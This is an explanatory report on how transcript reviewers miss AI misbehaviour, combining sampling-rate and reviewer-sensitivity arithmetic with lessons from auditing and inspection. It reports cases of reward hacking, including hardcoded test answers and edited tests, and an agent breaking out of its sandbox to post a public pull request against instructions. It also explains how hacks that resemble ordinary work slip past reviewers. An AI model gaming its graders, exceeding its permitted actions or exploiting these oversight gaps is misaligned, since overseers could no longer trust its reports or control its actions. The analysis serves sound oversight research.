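# How Reviewer Misses Compound Sampling Error in AI Transcript Review

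## Transcript review and the two ways it misses

Transcript review means reading the records of an AI system's activity to find out what the system did and whether it misbehaved. AI developers do this for the models they train, and government institutes and independent research groups do it for the models they test. Most of these transcripts come from AI agents, language models that work through a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. One agent run can produce a very long transcript, and one round of testing can include thousands of runs, so reviewers usually read only a sample.

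This kind of review can miss misbehaviour in two ways. The transcript that contains it may fall outside the sample, so nobody opens it, or a reviewer may open it and judge it harmless. A larger sample makes it less likely that a bad transcript goes unopened, but it does not make the reviewer better at recognising one.

### What a transcript contains

A transcript is the record of one AI run. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, it typically includes the initial task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and their outputs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also lists items that only some logs have, such as the model's written-out reasoning, timestamps, error codes and the score for the run.

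These records are long. An early case study at the AI Security Institute covered agents based on nine models and 71 hacking challenges. It produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel.

### Why people read them, and why only some

Developers read transcripts during training because training can reinforce the wrong behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including any tricks that earned a high score. A check at the start of training is not enough, because the model keeps changing. Xiaomi audited agent runs throughout training because, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the model may discover shortcuts that earlier screening of the training tasks did not find. In the case studies in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reading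 outputs from only the first and last versions of a model could reveal cheating, but the investigators who also established when it began read outputs from versions in between.

Evaluators, by contrast, review transcripts because a score doesn't show why an agent passed or failed. An agent that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have refused to try; one agent in the AI Security Institute's case study refused in 10% of its attempts. An agent that passes may have cheated. After the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other evaluators found that agents can use their tools to cheat, CAISI built a tool to search its past evaluation transcripts for cheating. All five frontier models in a UK test of hacking skills tried to get around the rules, as The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

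Once a system is in public use, its transcripts come from real users, and reviewers look for more than cheating. Dubois and colleagues give the example of a chatbot where only 5% of conversations involve mental health crises. They advise reviewers to sample these conversations at a higher rate than the rest because so much depends on how the system handles them.

Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript by hand impractical for large datasets, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes manual inspection by experts as not scalable. Reviewers can instead sample transcripts at random or pick runs that look odd, such as a success in suspiciously few steps, which might mean that the agent found an unintended shortcut. To save more time, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. But CAISI warns that spot-checking may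 not be enough to catch infrequent behaviour like cheating.

### A simple reward hack

Much of the misbehaviour that reviewers look for is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the task or its grader instead of doing the task as intended. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a program that counts the days between two dates, and checks it with three tests, one of which expects the answer 60 for 1 January to 1 March 2024. The agent reads the tests and writes a program that stores the three expected answers and returns the one that matches the input dates, without doing any calendar arithmetic. The program passes every test but doesn't work for any other pair of dates.

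Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety document published with the model, reports that the model occasionally returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution. Sometimes it changed the tests to match its code. User testing did not identify this behaviour because it was infrequent in normal use and mostly appeared after several attempts at a programming task. Automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts. The forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* reproduces the passage.

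The boundaries of the definition are less settled than the example suggests. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the developers' account of the agent model of that name, does not count ordinary errors or unfinished work as reward hacking, and confirms a case only when a specific action can be linked to manipulation of the evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published 10,919 agent transcripts labelled by type of behaviour. It files hardcoded answers under "miscellaneous", separate from what it calls generalized reward hacking, and says they might matter less than attempts to bypass the scoring. Two careful reviewers could therefore read the date program above and disagree about what to report.

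### Opened, and passed as harmless

Radiologists have studied misses of this sort for decades, because many cancers that are visible in the image go unreported. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a study in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest x-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician never looked at the nodule (a search error). In about 25%, the clinician looked at it briefly and moved on (a recognition error). In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at it for a long time or repeatedly but did not report it (a decision error).

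The same division works for transcripts, although there is no reason to expect the same proportions in text as in x-rays.

A reviewer may never read the relevant passage. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces *HackBench*, a test set of 169 agent transcripts with known reward hacks, most of which the researchers inserted. The median transcript has over one million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. Someone who reads only the start and end of such a transcript can easily miss that command. Reviewers also may not know what they skipped. Wu and Wolfe recount an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked twelve places where they thought they had looked. Their memory was no better than their guesses about where somebody else might have looked. Memory for reading may be better than memory for viewing pictures, but the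 result is a reason not to take "I went through the whole log" as proof.

A reviewer may also reach the passage and not notice the evidence in it. In the date example, the evidence is three pairs of dates and three numbers in the middle of a program, and a tired reader could take them for test data. Knowing what to look for makes this kind of miss less likely but does not eliminate it. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) consider it almost inevitable that people sometimes miss things even when they know what they are looking for, and one of their examples is an editor looking for typos.

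Finally, a reviewer may notice the passage and judge it acceptable. The stored answers might look like a reasonable way to save computing time, or like a placeholder that the agent meant to replace. The agent's comments can encourage this judgment. In one of METR's examples, an agent wrote code to simulate search results and added a comment that a real implementation would do actual web searches. To guard against this, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instructs its AI judge to look at what the response does and not to treat an assistant's explanations as faithful accounts of its intent or behaviour.

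It is often hard to tell afterwards which kind of miss occurred. Even with eye trackers, the line between recognition and decision is somewhat arbitrary. Kundel and Nodine drew it at 600 milliseconds of looking, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* cautions that a single cut-off may misclassify errors, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. More reading time helps a reviewer who did not get to the passage, but does little for one who saw it and thought it was fine. That reviewer needs a clearer rule about what counts.

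### Sampling risk and nonsampling risk

Financial auditors face the same two problems and have a separate name for each. An auditor checks a sample of a company's transactions for misstatements, which are wrong or missing entries. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets US auditing standards, divides the uncertainty in this work into two kinds in *AS 2315*.

Sampling risk is the possibility that the auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the auditor would reach by applying the same test in the same way to every item. The smaller the sample, the greater this risk. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong. Paragraph .11 of the PCAOB standard includes the case of an auditor who examines a document but fails to recognise a misstatement in it, which would make the procedure ineffective "even if he were to examine all items". The PCAOB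 has adopted an amendment to this paragraph, effective 15 December 2026. The international standard also separates the two risks. In the UK, the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) lists failure to recognise a misstatement as an example of non-sampling risk, and in Ireland, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) retains the definition of that risk.

The definition of sampling risk compares an auditor's conclusion from a sample with what the same auditor would have concluded from the full set of documents, not with the truth. Sample-size calculations have the same limit. If a statistician tells a review team that its sample of transcripts is large enough, this means that reading the rest would probably not have changed the team's conclusion. If the team cannot recognise a certain kind of reward hack, reading the rest would not have helped, and the statistician's calculation does not account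 for that.

Nonsampling risk also includes the choice of an unsuitable procedure. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books, which cannot reveal debts the company never recorded. Similarly, *BenchShield* (2026) explains that a transcript shows what an agent attempted, but a reviewer needs the grader's source code to establish which attempts could affect the evaluation, and the outcome record to establish whether an attempt reached the reward. A reviewer who has only the transcript can read every line attentively and still lack the evidence for either.

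The PCAOB holds that adequate planning and supervision, together with proper conduct of a firm's practice, can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. It would be premature to assume the same of transcript review, which, as Dubois and colleagues point out, still lacks a standardised approach.

### Putting the two failures into numbers

Prevalence, written p, is the share of all transcripts that contain the behaviour reviewers are looking for, and it can be very low. The developers of Occamy-1.0 audited 4,352 transcripts and confirmed four cases of reward hacking, about 0.09%, all from repeated runs of the same task. Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of runs throughout the training of MiMo-V2.6. Both figures count only cases the auditors recognised and confirmed, so the true prevalence may be higher. METR's collection includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed benign without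 a manual review, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would be roughly 490 transcripts.

The sampling rate, f, is the share of all transcripts that a reviewer opens. When reviewers draw at random, f is also the chance that they open any given transcript. When they choose transcripts that look suspicious, the chance is higher for some transcripts and lower for others.

Sensitivity, s, is the probability that a reviewer who opens a transcript containing the behaviour recognises and reports it. Every kind of miss in the previous sections lowers s, whether the reviewer did not reach the passage, did not notice it or excused it. A team knows its sampling rate from its work plan, but it cannot work out its sensitivity from the reviewer's findings, because they leave out the cases the reviewer missed. To measure s, somebody has to establish by other means which transcripts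 contain the behaviour. Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend that people using automated tools that report only flagged transcripts also check a sample of the unflagged ones.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that a reviewer or monitor flags. A monitor is a language model or other program that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Sensitivity means little without the false positive rate, since a reviewer who flagged every transcript would have perfect sensitivity but be useless. For this reason, METR reports how many bad runs its monitors catch at a fixed false positive rate of 5%.

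The effective detection probability, which is the chance that reviewers catch a given bad transcript, is the sampling rate f multiplied by the sensitivity s. Suppose a team reads 1 transcript in 100, drawn at random, and its reviewers recognise half of the bad transcripts they open. The team's chance of catching a given bad transcript is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%. Out of 200 bad transcripts, the team would on average open two and recognise one.

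## How sampling rate and reviewer sensitivity multiply

The product f × s is the chance of catching a particular bad transcript. A review team usually also wants to know how likely it is to catch any misbehaviour at all, and how much there could still be if it finds none. It can use the same product to work out both.

In this section's example, 1,000 of the 1,000,000 transcripts in a pool contain a reward hack, so the prevalence p is 0.001, or 0.1%. A team draws 1,000 transcripts at random and reads each once. Since teams rarely know their own sensitivity s, the example uses three values: a perfect reviewer (s = 1), one who recognises half of the hacks (s = 0.5) and one who recognises a fifth (s = 0.2).

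### From one transcript to a whole sample

A drawn transcript contains a hack with probability p, and if it does, the reviewer recognises the hack with probability s. Each draw therefore leads to a catch with probability p × s. If p is 0.001 and the reviewer recognises half of the hacks, this is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

The draw leads to no catch with probability 1 − ps. For the whole review to find nothing, this has to happen n times in a row, which has probability (1 − ps)^n. The rest is the chance that the team catches something:

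chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

When ps is small, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−nps), where e is about 2.718 and nps is the average number of catches. In the example, the team opens one bad transcript on average, so nps is 1 for the perfect reviewer, 0.5 for the reviewer who recognises half and 0.2 for the one who recognises a fifth. Their chances of catching at least one bad transcript are about 63%, 39% and 18%.

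We can also start from the bad transcripts, as *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) does for diseased animals. Each bad transcript goes uncaught with probability 1 − fs, so the chance of catching at least one of d bad transcripts is about 1 − (1 − fs)^d. With 1,000 bad transcripts, a sampling rate of f = 0.001 and s = 0.5, this again comes to 39%. This version is better when a team reads a large part of the pool, because each draw then noticeably changes what is left to draw from.

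The sample size n and the sensitivity s appear in the exponent nps only as a product. When bad transcripts are rare, a reviewer of sensitivity s who reads n transcripts therefore does almost exactly as well as a perfect reviewer who reads n × s, the effective sample size. The 1,000 transcripts in the example are equivalent to 500 for a team that recognises half of the hacks, and to 200 for a team that recognises a fifth. If slower reading raises s but leaves time for fewer transcripts, it improves detection only if n × s rises.

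### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the team draws transcripts at random, so it does not apply when a team picks suspicious transcripts on purpose. It also does not apply when people take what is easy to reach, as they often do in practice. Jones's *National Plant Protection Organization (NPPO) Invasive Pest Safeguarding Using JMP* describes inspectors of imported plants who sample the boxes nearest the truck's tailgate, even when the protocol calls for a random sample. A transcript team that reads the most recent or the shortest runs does much the same.

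The bad transcripts can also all come from one task, as the confirmed hacks did in the Occamy-1.0 audit. Sampling individual transcripts at random still works in this case, but a team that picks a few tasks and reads every run of each would probably not pick that task.

The formula also uses a single value of s, although some hacks are easier to spot than others. Sergeant's formulas account for this with the average sensitivity across everything in the sample. But that average has to match the mix in the pool, and it can hide a kind of behaviour that reviewers never recognise.

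Misses also have to be independent, so that missing one hack does not make the reviewer more likely to miss the next. Independence is doubtful when a team does not know a certain trick exists, because it will miss every instance.

Finally, the formula does not account for false alarms. It assumes that somebody rechecks every flagged transcript and clears the harmless ones. Jones considers this realistic for plant inspection, where positive findings get so much attention that inspectors eventually resolve them. But rechecking can reduce sensitivity. APHIS, the animal and plant health agency of the US Department of Agriculture, warns that a testing protocol designed to produce almost no false positives will also be less sensitive, and that the sample size has to account for the sensitivity of the whole protocol. Suppose the first reader recognises half of the hacks and the person who checks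 the flags upholds 90% of the correct ones. The sensitivity of the review is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

### How many transcripts a team has to read

To find the sample size for a given chance of success, set the chance of finding nothing to the risk the team will accept and solve for n. For a 95% chance of at least one catch, the risk is 5%, and the result is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps), or about 3 / (ps)

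The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded. In the example, a perfect reviewer has to read about 3,000 transcripts. A reviewer who recognises half the hacks has to read about 6,000, and one who recognises a fifth has to read about 15,000.

The following table gives the chance of at least one catch in the example pool for several sample sizes.

| Transcripts read | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.2 |
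|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 45% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 86% |

In the top row, the chance of a catch is nearly proportional to sensitivity, so a reviewer who recognises half as many hacks has about half the chance. This happens whenever nps is well below 1, because the team will then open at most one or two bad transcripts, and a catch depends on the reviewer recognising them. In the bottom row, the team opens ten bad transcripts on average. A reviewer who misses half of them will almost certainly recognise at least one of the others, so the misses barely reduce the chance of a catch, though at s = 0.2 they still reduce it by 14 percentage points.

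Reading more transcripts can make up for weak reviewers when a team wants to know whether a model ever cheats. But the average number of catches stays proportional to s at every sample size. With 10,000 transcripts, the perfect reviewer reports ten hacks on average, the second reviewer five and the third two. A team that uses weak reviewers to estimate how often the model cheats will therefore get an answer that is too low, however many transcripts they read, unless it corrects for s.

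The table also shows why a fixed percentage is a poor rule for choosing a sample size. Jones describes a US guideline of inspecting 2% of a shipment, which is too much for large shipments and too little for small ones. Likewise, a team with s = 0.5 that reads 1% of the million transcripts in the example reads 10,000 and has a 99% chance of catching something. If it reads 1% of a pool of 10,000 with the same prevalence, it reads 100 and has a 5% chance.

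### How older fields plan for missed detections

Fields that inspect physical things worked out these formulas long before anyone reviewed AI transcripts.

The closest match is plant inspection. Countries that import plants and fruit check a sample of each consignment for pests, following rules set under a treaty, the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC). The IPPC's sampling standard, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), uses the term "efficacy of detection" for the equivalent of s, the probability that an inspection of an infested unit will find the pest. According to the standard, inspectors should not assume that this is 100%, because pests can be hard to see, infected plants may have no symptoms and people make mistakes. It suggests 80% as an example.

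The standard accounts for this by labelling the columns of its sample-size tables with the infestation level multiplied by the efficacy, p × s. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of detecting a 1% infestation in a very large consignment, and who never misses a pest, uses the 1% column and needs to inspect 298 units. An inspector who misses half of the infested units uses the 0.5% column and needs 597. Jones derives the same adjustment and gets 299 units for perfect inspection, 448 when inspectors recognise two thirds of infested units, and 598 when they recognise half.

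Finding the right value of s is harder than doing the arithmetic. Jones knew of only one study that had measured it for inspections of this kind, a 1995 test by Gould in which inspectors cut open fruit infested with fruit-fly larvae. They detected between 17.9% and 83.5% of the infested fruit, and the number of larvae found varied considerably from one inspector to another. An inspector looking for a 1% infestation has to cut open about 360 pieces of fruit at the top of that range and about 1,700 at the bottom. For boxes of plants, Jones relied on expert opinion that inspectors would detect an infested box at least half the time.

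Some veterinary surveys aim instead to show that animals are free of a disease, which a country or farm may have to do before exporting them. Vets test a sample and hope to find no infected animals. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, observed that most earlier surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and called these assumptions "virtually always invalid". Their method works with imperfect tests and small herds, and vets can apply it with Ausvet's online tool, *1-Stage Freedom analysis*. Where a test produces false positives, the method also sets a cut-off for how many positive results vets can accept before they reject the claim that the herd is free of the disease.

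Cameron and Baldock's approach assumes that the test's sensitivity is known exactly. Green (2025), in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, notes that this can make samples too small and instead uses a range of likely values. In the transcript example, suppose a team considers sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely. The average is 0.5, so the team might decide to read 6,000 transcripts. Its chance of a catch is then about 70% if sensitivity is 0.2 and about 99% if it is 0.8. These average to 85%, short of the intended 95%, because the lower sensitivity reduces the chance by more than the higher one raises it.

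Ecologists who search sample plots for a rare species need to know how many plots are enough. Green and Young (1993) published a formula that assumes surveyors notice every animal in a plot. Delgado (2022), in *Detecting target species*, extends it to surveyors who overlook some. With an average of one animal per 1,000 plots and a 5% limit on the risk of missing the species, the original formula gives 2,996 plots. If surveyors overlook half of the animals, Delgado's version gives 5,992. These numbers are nearly the same as those in the transcript example. Surveyors who ignored their own misses and searched only 2,996 plots would have about a 22% risk of missing the species.

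Unlike the transcript formula, Delgado's model applies the probability of a miss to each animal separately, so a surveyor misses a plot with three animals only by overlooking all three. A transcript with several incriminating steps may be easier to catch for the same reason. This would not help with the median HackBench transcript, which has only one hacking command.

*A Study on Overestimating a Given Fraction Defective by an Imperfect Inspector* (Yang and Chang, 2014) reviews research on factory inspection errors since the 1970s. Collins and colleagues calculated how these errors change the chance that a buyer accepts a batch of goods, and suggested designing sampling plans that account for them. Sylla and Drury later worked out the sample size and the permitted number of defects for inspectors who both miss defective items and reject good ones.

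### What a review that finds nothing can rule out

Suppose the team in the example reads its 1,000 transcripts and finds no hacks. This happens 37% of the time with a perfect reviewer, 61% with s = 0.5 and 82% with s = 0.2. The team can put an upper limit on how many hacks the pool is likely to contain, but it cannot conclude that there are none.

The limit comes from the same equation, this time solved for p. The team looks for the prevalence at which a review like this one would find nothing only 5% of the time. That means e^(−nps) = 0.05, so nps is about 3, and

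95% upper bound on prevalence ≈ 3 / (ns)

With 1,000 transcripts and a perfect reviewer, the bound is 0.3%. With s = 0.5 it is 0.6%, and with s = 0.2 it is 1.5%. In a pool of a million, these bounds are 3,000, 6,000 and 15,000 bad transcripts. If the team assumes its reviewers are perfect when they recognise only a fifth of the hacks, it will report a bound of 0.3% where it should report 1.5%. The team can't detect this mistake from a clean result, because good and bad reviewers both report zero when the sample contains no hacks.

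If the prevalence were above this bound, the review would have had at least a 95% chance of finding something. The team can't conclude from this alone that the prevalence has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that also requires an estimate of how likely misbehaviour was before the review started.

Sergeant also gives a formula for the probability that the pool is free of hacks after a clean review. Suppose the team starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the pool is free of hacks, and that otherwise the prevalence is 0.1%. After a clean review of 1,000 transcripts, the probability that the pool is free of hacks rises to 73% with a perfect reviewer, 62% with s = 0.5, and only 55% with s = 0.2.

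### What happens when a team reads everything

Reading the whole pool sets the sampling rate f to 1 and removes all sampling error. The chance of catching a given bad transcript, f × s, then equals the reviewer sensitivity s. If only one transcript in a pool of one million contains a hack, a team that reads them all with s = 0.5 still has a 50% chance of missing it.

Each additional bad transcript gives the team another chance to catch one. Sergeant's formula for the chance of detection when an entire population is tested is 1 − (1 − s)^d, where d is the number of diseased animals or, here, bad transcripts. A team with s = 0.5 that reads everything needs at least five bad transcripts in the pool for a 95% chance of catching one. With s = 0.2, it needs at least 14. If the pool contains fewer, no sample size is large enough, and Green's software, which searches for the smallest adequate sample,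 stops with an error message indicating that even testing the entire population is not sufficient.

With 1,000 bad transcripts in the pool, as in the example, a team that reads everything is practically certain to catch some, but it will miss about 500 at s = 0.5 and about 800 at s = 0.2. Whether those misses matter depends on the team's purpose. One catch may be enough to learn that a training task has a loophole. If the team wants to remove every hacked run from a training set, several hundred will remain. And if a behaviour is so serious that a single instance matters, reading every transcript once gives at most a probability of s of catching that instance.

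### Correcting an observed rate

A team that catches hacks will often want to estimate how common they are. Dividing the number of flagged transcripts by the number read can give an estimate that is too low, because reviewers miss some hacks, or too high, because they flag some transcripts that contain none. In medicine, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Rogan and Gladen, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction that statisticians now call the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

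*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. Let r be the share of transcripts that the reviewer flags, and let a be the false positive rate. Some flags are on bad transcripts that the reviewer recognises, and these make up s × p of the total. The others are on harmless transcripts and make up a × (1 − p). Together,

r = sp + a(1 − p)

Solving this for p gives the estimator, here in the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses:

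p = (r − a) / (s − a)

In an example on RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, a vet tests 150 cows for brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and 45 of them (30%) test positive. The test detects 96% of infected cows and gives a false positive for 11% of healthy ones. The corrected estimate is (0.30 − 0.11) / (0.96 − 0.11) ≈ 0.22, or about 22% of the herd, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 32%.

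The correction works well here because brucellosis is common in the herd. Reward hacks may be much rarer, in which case most flags are false. Suppose a team reads 10,000 transcripts from the example pool, recognises half of the hacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. About 10 of the transcripts contain hacks, and the team flags 5 of those and about 100 harmless ones. The raw rate is 1.05%, more than ten times the true prevalence of 0.1%, even though the team missed half of the hacks.

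Yang and Chang studied this effect in Korean factories that make backlights for flat screens. Quality managers there suspected that the buyer's inspectors always overstated the share of defective units. In a trial, they used an inspector who rejected 0.86% of good units and missed 4.50% of defective ones, and concluded that overstatement was the more likely outcome. Yang and Chang then proved that an inspector with constant error rates always overstates the share of defects when the true share is below a threshold, which in this report's notation is a / (a + 1 − s). The threshold is about 16% for the inspector in the trial. For the transcript team with s = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, it is about 2%, well above the prevalence in the example.

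The Rogan-Gladen estimator recovers the true 0.1% when the values of s and a are exact, but a small error in a can make the estimate badly wrong. If the team believes that its false positive rate is 0.9% when it is actually 1%, the estimate triples to 0.3%. If it believes the rate is 1.1%, the estimate is −0.1%, which is impossible. Sergeant notes that the formula can produce negative values, and that it fails when s equals a, because the reviewer then flags good and bad transcripts equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that when s and a are close, the correction becomes unstable and its confidence intervals can widen sharply.

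To use the estimator, a team needs measured values of s and a. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers, takes both values from a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers. Such a set can be small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used 164 pairs of review comments to check an automated judge that decided whether the comments in each pair were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied these error rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two human reviewers, although the calibration set contained no pairs of that kind. It describes the assumption that the error rates carry over as plausible but untested.

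A calibration set of that size would not be enough for rare misbehaviour. Three false flags in 94 harmless cases are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%, and telling 1.0% from 1.1% would take tens of thousands of harmless transcripts. Rereading the 105 flagged transcripts and clearing the harmless ones takes far less work. If the team upholds every genuine flag on this second reading, the false positive rate falls to zero and the estimator becomes p = r / s, the confirmed rate divided by the team's sensitivity.

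The confirmed rate in the Occamy-1.0 audit was 0.092%. The corrected estimate is 0.18% if the auditors recognised half of the hacks they examined, and 0.46% if they recognised a fifth.

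## Three views of what human review of transcripts can find

Corrections like the one for the Occamy-1.0 audit depend on how many hacks reviewers recognise, and people who work with transcripts disagree about how much a reviewer can see. One view is that reading a sample is enough, because misbehaviour that matters recurs and looks odd. Another is that human judgement is the main limitation, because capable systems can produce work whose faults people cannot see. Several developers and evaluators have adopted a third approach, in which machines read every transcript and people check what the machines flag. The views overlap in practice, and some researchers have argued for more than one.

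### Reading a sample is enough

In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025), Husain and Shankar, who teach AI testing, describe a method that relies on small samples. A reviewer, preferably an expert in the product's field, takes notes on at least 30 transcripts and groups the failures into categories. An AI agent then searches the remaining transcripts for likely instances of the same failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects its suggestions. The reviewer stops at "theoretical saturation", when further reading no longer reveals new kinds of failure or changes the existing categories. Husain and Shankar suggest a working pool of roughly 100 varied transcripts. For products already in use, *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends at least 100 new transcripts in each review cycle and 10 to 20 a week in between, with a focus on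 outliers such as unusually long conversations.

These numbers suit products whose failures are common. If a failure occurs in 5% of transcripts and the reviewer recognises half of the cases, reading 100 random transcripts gives a 92% chance of catching it at least once. If the failure occurs in 0.1% of transcripts, the chance is 5%. Picking varied transcripts may work better than picking at random. A team that reaches saturation, and so stops finding new kinds of failure, has not necessarily found them all, since the same thing happens when reviewers cannot recognise the kinds that remain.

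Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar case for small sets of test tasks. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, and adds that detecting smaller effects in more mature agents may require larger sets. If reward hacks become rarer as developers fix the obvious ones, reviewers will likewise need larger samples of transcripts to find them.

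Some people argue that sampling transcripts can catch even rare misbehaviour. They reason that training reinforces any hack that scores well, so the model will use it again, on the same task and perhaps on similar ones, and the hack will end up in many transcripts. The team needs to recognise it only once and can then search every transcript for it.

Reading a small random sample can be enough to make catching a common hack likely. Suppose a team reads 0.1% of the transcripts from a training run, drawn at random, and recognises half of the hacks it reads. Its chance of catching any particular bad transcript is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. But if the hack appears in 10,000 transcripts, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − 0.0005)^10,000, or about 0.7%, so the team has a 99.3% chance of catching at least one. If it recognises only a fifth of the hacks, the chance is still 86%.

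With the same numbers, the team first catches the hack at about its 2,000th occurrence on average (1 / 0.0005), and it takes about 6,000 occurrences to make a catch 95% likely. That many misses may be acceptable for a trick that inflates test scores, because the developer can repair the task and train again, but they are much less acceptable for an agent that breaks into another company's computers.

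Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, write that for safety evaluation "all that may be required is a small number of identified incidents". Their example is a coding agent that deletes a database, which is rare but easy for a person to verify. They conclude that the evaluator should concentrate on not missing such cases. Even if a few incidents are enough as proof, finding them takes a sensitive search. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes a tool that does part of this search by updating the list of failure types as a person annotates transcripts and checking earlier records for each new pattern.

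### Are perverse results easy to see?

People also defend sampling by arguing that perverse results are conspicuous. They expect a system that pursues the wrong goal to eventually do something no reasonable person would have asked for, and they expect a reader who comes across this to notice. Sensitivity would then be high for the cases that matter most.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a good example from a test of an internal model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest instructions called for a pull request, a public proposal to change the project's code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the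 outside network, and then posted the pull request. Nobody needs special training to see that this broke the rules. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

Failures can also be obvious in the text of a transcript. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for reading transcripts, reports that GPT-4o repeatedly failed at a task and then produced nonsense about "chestnut facts".

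Examples like these are weaker evidence than they seem because they include only failures that somebody noticed. Those will look conspicuous even if most failures are not. Only a test on known hacks can show how many are easy to see.

### Finding what nobody thought to search for

Another reason to have people read transcripts without a specific question in mind is that they may find problems nobody has written a test for. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even the most rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will discover.

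An employee of Sentry, which sells software for monitoring applications, built an assistant to help people plan their visit to a conference and asked it for famous speakers. According to Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026), the assistant named several people, including an invented founder of an AI company. The transcript showed that the assistant had called a data tool, which made the answer look well supported. A reader had to open the tool's output to see that it listed conference tracks and no speakers. The employee thought an automated test would probably have caught the error, but that nobody would have written such a test before seeing a model do this. Sentry has a commercial interest in people reading transcripts, since its software displays them, but the example does not depend on its product.

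Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a less obvious case. Buleandra, who works at Anthropic, had test results showing that a newer model did much better than its predecessor. He read the transcripts before sending the results to the research team. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the testing software. After he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. The score had given him no reason to look for such a defect.

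Reading a handful of transcripts takes little time, and UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, advises teams to inspect at least a few by hand before any automated analysis, to get a sense of their structure and content. AI systems can also find the unexpected. For example, Docent, the AI system that Transluce built to analyse transcripts, picked out the "chestnut facts" episode.

### The reader is the weak link

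In the examples above, a person who reached the right passage could see what was wrong. With more capable systems, the reader may lack the knowledge to recognise a fault. Suppose an agent analyses a medical dataset and chooses a statistical method that makes a weak result look strong. The transcript shows every command, but a reader who doesn't know when that method is appropriate will see an ordinary analysis.

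*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) studied this sort of cheating by research agents. In one setting the agents were free to cheat, and they readily read the evaluation labels, added test data to their training data or made up a metric. A review panel that saw only the submitted work cleared 33 of 505 such runs (6.5%). The panel did not clear the other 472, which gives some support to the conspicuousness argument, but the hacks that passed tended to "resemble ordinary work". Reading more of an agent's history helped reveal them, but did not always settle whether the method supported the scientific claim.

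The strong version of the view, that more reading adds little, goes further than that finding. It is easiest to defend for hacks that readers almost never recognise. Suppose the team from the recurrence example reads 0.1% of transcripts, and its readers recognise a certain hack in one in a hundred of the instances they read. With 10,000 instances, the chance of catching at least one falls from 99% to about 10%. To get back to 99%, the team would have to read 50 times as many transcripts or make its readers 50 times as likely to recognise the hack.

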